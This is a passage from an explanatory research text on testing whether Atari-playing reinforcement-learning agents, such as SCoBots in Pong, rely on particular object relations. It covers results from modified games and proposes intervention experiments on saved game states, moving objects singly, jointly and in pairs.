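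SCoBots lost less than 30% of their original score in nine of the 15 games used in the human comparison, but in two of those, Boxing and Breakout, the researchers had only changed colours. In Kangaroo, SCoBots scored zero in both versions. The other five games were Bowling, Bank Heist, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, and in the last four every type of object-centric agent lost at least 85% of its score. Describing the screen as objects helped when colours changed but gave little protection when the objects' behaviour or arrangement changed.

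### Was the situation simply unfamiliar?

A fall in score after a change does not prove that the agent relied on whatever the researchers changed. A network may fail because the new situation is unlike anything in its training, even if it never used the altered cue. In the study, for example, all six types of deep agent fell from at least 77 points to below zero in Boxing when the player's boxer turned red, although no distance, speed or rule had changed.

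The researchers reply that people kept or improved their scores, which is broadly right. The average human score rose in 13 of the 15 games and fell in two, from 269 to 242 in Bank Heist and by about a third in Ms. Pac-Man, where players faced a different maze. But everyone played the altered game last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. In Asterix, even the random agent's score rose ninefold, which suggests that the altered game awards more points.

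This reply addresses the worry that the altered games are harder. It mostly doesn't answer the original objection, because a person can notice a change and adjust within fifteen minutes, while the researchers did not let the agents learn anything new. People could do well in LazyEnemy whether or not the agents had been copying the opponent.

The semantic-vector agents provide better evidence for Pong. Their scores in Boxing and Breakout stayed the same when the colours changed, so a new look cannot explain their failure in LazyEnemy. That leaves the unfamiliar combination of a moving ball and a stationary opponent. LazyEnemy changes the opponent's height, speed and distance from the ball all at once, and the final score adds up thousands of decisions made under these conditions. To find out which of these changes matters, researchers need to change fewer things at once and look at individual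 actions.

### Moving one object in a frozen game

Researchers have already tested specific suspicions this way in work on importance maps. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour that other researchers had based on such maps. Only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues tested similar claims themselves using Toybox, a re-implementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter set any part of the game's state.

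In one of their games, Amidar, the player has to cover a network of paths while avoiding enemies. Enemies near the player seemed to stand out on the maps, so the researchers suspected that the agent had learned to watch for close ones. They moved enemies nearer and further away and measured how strongly the map highlighted them. Under this intervention, the correlation between distance and highlighting was between −0.06 and 0.04 for all five enemies. For one enemy it was −0.03, compared with −0.28 in ordinary play, which had suggested a modest effect of closeness.

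Atrey and colleagues measured the maps in this test, not the agent's actions, so the agent may still have run from nearby enemies. The same intervention can test the action directly. An experimenter can save the game at some moment, move one object, and compare the action the policy then chooses with the one it chose before the change.

For Pong, let $p$, $o$ and $b$ be the heights of the agent's paddle, the opponent's paddle and the ball. Let $g(p,o,b)$ be 1 if the policy moves up and 0 if it does anything else. For a network that chooses at random, $g$ can be its probability of moving up. The effect of moving the opponent by $d$ pixels is

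$$E_o(d) = g(p,\,o+d,\,b) - g(p,\,o,\,b).$$

If this is zero at every moment and for every $d$, the agent does not use the opponent's height. In the invented moment, $p=120$, $o=98$ and $b=100$. Suppose one agent moves up when its paddle is more than 8 pixels lower than the opponent's, and another uses the same cutoff for the ball:

| Change to the saved game | Agent that copies the opponent | Agent that follows the ball |
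|---|---|---|
| None | Up | Up |
| Opponent moved to 130 | Not up | Up |
| Ball moved to 130 | Up | Not up |

The experimenter has to move the object in every frame the policy receives. Changing only the latest position would make the opponent seem to jump from 96 to 130 in one step, and the agent might react to that impossible speed. Most deep Atari agents read four frames, so the opponent has to be 32 pixels lower in all four. An agent with a longer memory is harder to test because it may remember where the opponent was before. Atrey and colleagues warn that their method would not work well for making repeated changes to the game when testing such agents.

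One moment reveals little about a whole policy, so the test should be repeated at $N$ saved moments. For a policy that always makes the same choice in the same situation, the share of actions that change is

$$F_o(d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl|g(p_i,\,o_i+d,\,b_i) - g(p_i,\,o_i,\,b_i)\bigr|.$$

The path through the SCoBots tree showed that the gap between the paddles can affect the agent's choice of action. This number would measure how often it does.

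It also helps with the objection about unfamiliar situations, because the move can be very small. In ordinary play the opponent is typically about 4 pixels from the ball's height anyway, so shifting it by 4 pixels produces a screen much like those the agent saw in training. An agent with the 8-pixel rule changes its action only if the gap between the paddles was within 4 pixels of the cutoff. If that gap is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 16 pixels, its density near the cutoff is about 0.022 per pixel, and

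$$F_o(4) \approx 0.022 \times 4 \approx 9\%.$$

In 1,000 saved moments, about 90 actions would change, compared with none for an agent that ignores the opponent. A real policy combines the gap with other conditions, so fewer of its actions would probably change, but even a few dozen changes would be hard to explain unless the policy used the gap.

### Measuring how much each cue counts

An agent may also aim its paddle at a mixture of the two heights, $\lambda\,o + (1-\lambda)\,b$. The weight $\lambda$ is hard to estimate from ordinary play, but an experimenter can measure it directly with a saved game.

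Keep the ball and the opponent where they are and try the agent's paddle at different heights, until the action switches between down and up. Call this switching height $T$. Then move the opponent by $d$ and find $T$ again:

$$\lambda = \frac{T(o+d,\,b) - T(o,\,b)}{d}$$

Suppose the agent gives the opponent's height a weight of 0.3 and the ball's height a weight of 0.7. With the opponent at 98 and the ball at 100, it aims for 99.4. If the opponent moves down 40 pixels and the ball stays put, it aims for 111.4. The switching height has moved 12 pixels, or 0.3 times the opponent's movement. That ratio would be 1 for an agent that only copies the opponent and 0 for one that only follows the ball.

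The formula assumes that the agent mixes the heights in the same proportion everywhere. INTERPRETER's Pong program took the opponent into account only while the ball was in the left half of the screen, so the formula would give different results in the two halves. Repeating the measurement with the ball in different places would reveal this.

### Moving two objects together

If only the gap between two objects matters, moving both by the same amount should make no difference. For the two paddles, this means

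$$g(p+d,\,o+d,\,b) = g(p,\,o,\,b) \quad \text{for every } d.$$

The reverse is also true. If the action stays the same under every such shift, we can always slide both paddles until the opponent is at height 0, which gives $g(p,o,b) = g(p-o,\,0,\,b)$. With the ball fixed, the action can then depend on the two paddles only through $p-o$. (The edges of the screen limit how far this works in practice.)

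An unchanged action after the joint move is not enough, because an agent that ignores both paddles would also pass. Moving only one paddle has to change the action. The joint move also has to start close to a cutoff, because at a gap of 60 pixels an agent may keep moving up after almost any small change.

Pong has a further complication, which is that moving both paddles also changes the agent's distance from the ball. The path in the SCoBots tree also tested that distance, so it would fail this test even though it uses the gap between the paddles. Moving other combinations helps to separate these influences:

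| Objects moved by the same amount | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Both paddles | Gap between the paddles | Both paddles' distances from the ball |
| Agent's paddle and ball | Agent's distance from the ball | Opponent's distance from both |
| Opponent's paddle and ball | Opponent's distance from the ball | Agent's distance from both |
| All three | All vertical distances between them | Heights on the screen |

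The last row tests whether the agent uses only relative heights. If the action changes when all three objects move together, absolute positions matter too, and a list of distances cannot fully describe the policy.

Atrey and colleagues ran a similar test in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Their agent's importance map highlighted a tunnel through the wall of bricks, which fits the popular idea that agents learn to aim the ball through such gaps. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting became weaker to the left and stronger to the right. The paddle was on the right, so its distance from the tunnel might have explained this. They then moved the ball and paddle too, but the original pattern did not return, which showed that the highlighting depended on screen position as well as on how the objects were arranged.

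That could happen for an innocent reason. The side walls of Breakout stay where they are, so moving everything else changes each object's distance from them, and a good player has to allow for bounces. Atrey and colleagues describe this kind of problem with a term from causality research, a "fat-hand" intervention, which alters other relevant things along with the thing under study. Their example is teleporting the agent to a new position.

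Moving Pong's opponent is slightly fat-handed too, because it changes the opponent's distance from the ball as well as from the agent. An agent that watches whether the opponent will reach the ball would react to the move even if it doesn't copy the opponent. The direction of the reaction helps distinguish this agent from one that copies, which should go up when the opponent goes up.

### Moving objects separately and jointly

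A third experiment measures whether two objects have an effect together that they do not have separately. It uses four versions of the same saved moment, with each object in its old or its new position. Using $p'$ and $o'$ for the new positions, the interaction is

$$I_{po} = g(p',o',b) - g(p',o,b) - g(p,o',b) + g(p,o,b).$$

This has the same form as the interaction scores for pairs of properties, but those scores average over situations the agent usually meets. Here the experimenter chooses the positions, so the result does not depend on how often they occur in normal play.

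Take the agent that copies the opponent, and lower each paddle by 32 pixels:

| | Opponent at 98 | Opponent at 130 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's paddle at 120** | Gap 22: up (1) | Gap −10: not up (0) |
| **Agent's paddle at 152** | Gap 54: up (1) | Gap 22: up (1) |

The interaction is $1 - 1 - 0 + 1 = 1$. Moving the opponent stops the agent from going up, but only if the agent's own paddle stays where it was. Moving both paddles, which goes from the top-left cell to the bottom-right, leaves the action unchanged. An agent that follows the ball at height 100 would move up in all four cells, so its interaction would be zero.

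The choice of what to measure can hide the comparison, however. Many networks first calculate a score for each action and then turn the scores into probabilities. Suppose the score for moving up is $w(p-o)$, where $w$ is a fixed weight. Then the interaction between the positions in that score is

$$w(p'-o') - w(p'-o) - w(p-o') + w(p-o) = 0,$$

although the agent is doing nothing except comparing the paddles. A difference is a sum with one minus sign, so each position contributes its own separate amount to the score. The interaction appears only when a cutoff or a probability turns the score into an action. An interaction of zero in a network's raw scores is therefore no reason to rule out a relation. The joint move does not have this weakness, because the score $w(p-o)$ stays the same when both paddles move by the same amount.

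### What the experimenter has to suspect

None of these tests requires a predefined list of relations. The experimenter needs to suspect that the agent relies on a relation between two objects and be able to move them, but doesn't need a function for the distance between them. The ball and two paddles in Pong form only three pairs, so someone could test them all. Twenty objects form 190 pairs, which is still practical for a computer, though most changes would have to be small to keep the game plausible.

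The experimenter may be able to see what kind of comparison the agent makes without having to guess. With the ball fixed, the two paddles can take about 156 heights each, which gives 24,336 combinations. A computer can run the policy on each combination and colour a square on a grid according to the action chosen. The boundaries between colours are horizontal or vertical if the agent responds to single positions, and diagonal if it compares the paddles. The diagonal boundary's distance from the main diagonal gives the cutoff, which is the height difference at which the action changes. A decision tree limited to single properties has to build this diagonal pattern from hundreds of small blocks.

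The picture covers only one ball position and speed, and only one pair. A rule such as "left of a ladder and on the same floor" would also appear as a band along one platform in a map of the player's horizontal and vertical positions. A rule that involves three objects and a speed needs many such maps, and the experimenter has to choose which to make.

Timing cues are often harder to change than positions. If the game keeps a counter in memory, as Freeway does for its slower cars, an experimenter can overwrite it. If the agent has to remember when the opponent last hit the ball, the game may have no such counter, and the experimenter then has to replay the preceding steps with a different delay.

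Some objects cannot be moved separately. The walls of Ms. Pac-Man's maze are not stored as objects in the console's memory, so HackAtari can only replace the whole maze with one from another level of the game. After this change, the PPO agents' scores fell from 7,225 points to about 350. The drop shows that the agents do not cope with new mazes, but it does not identify which corridor, turn or distance they had relied on.
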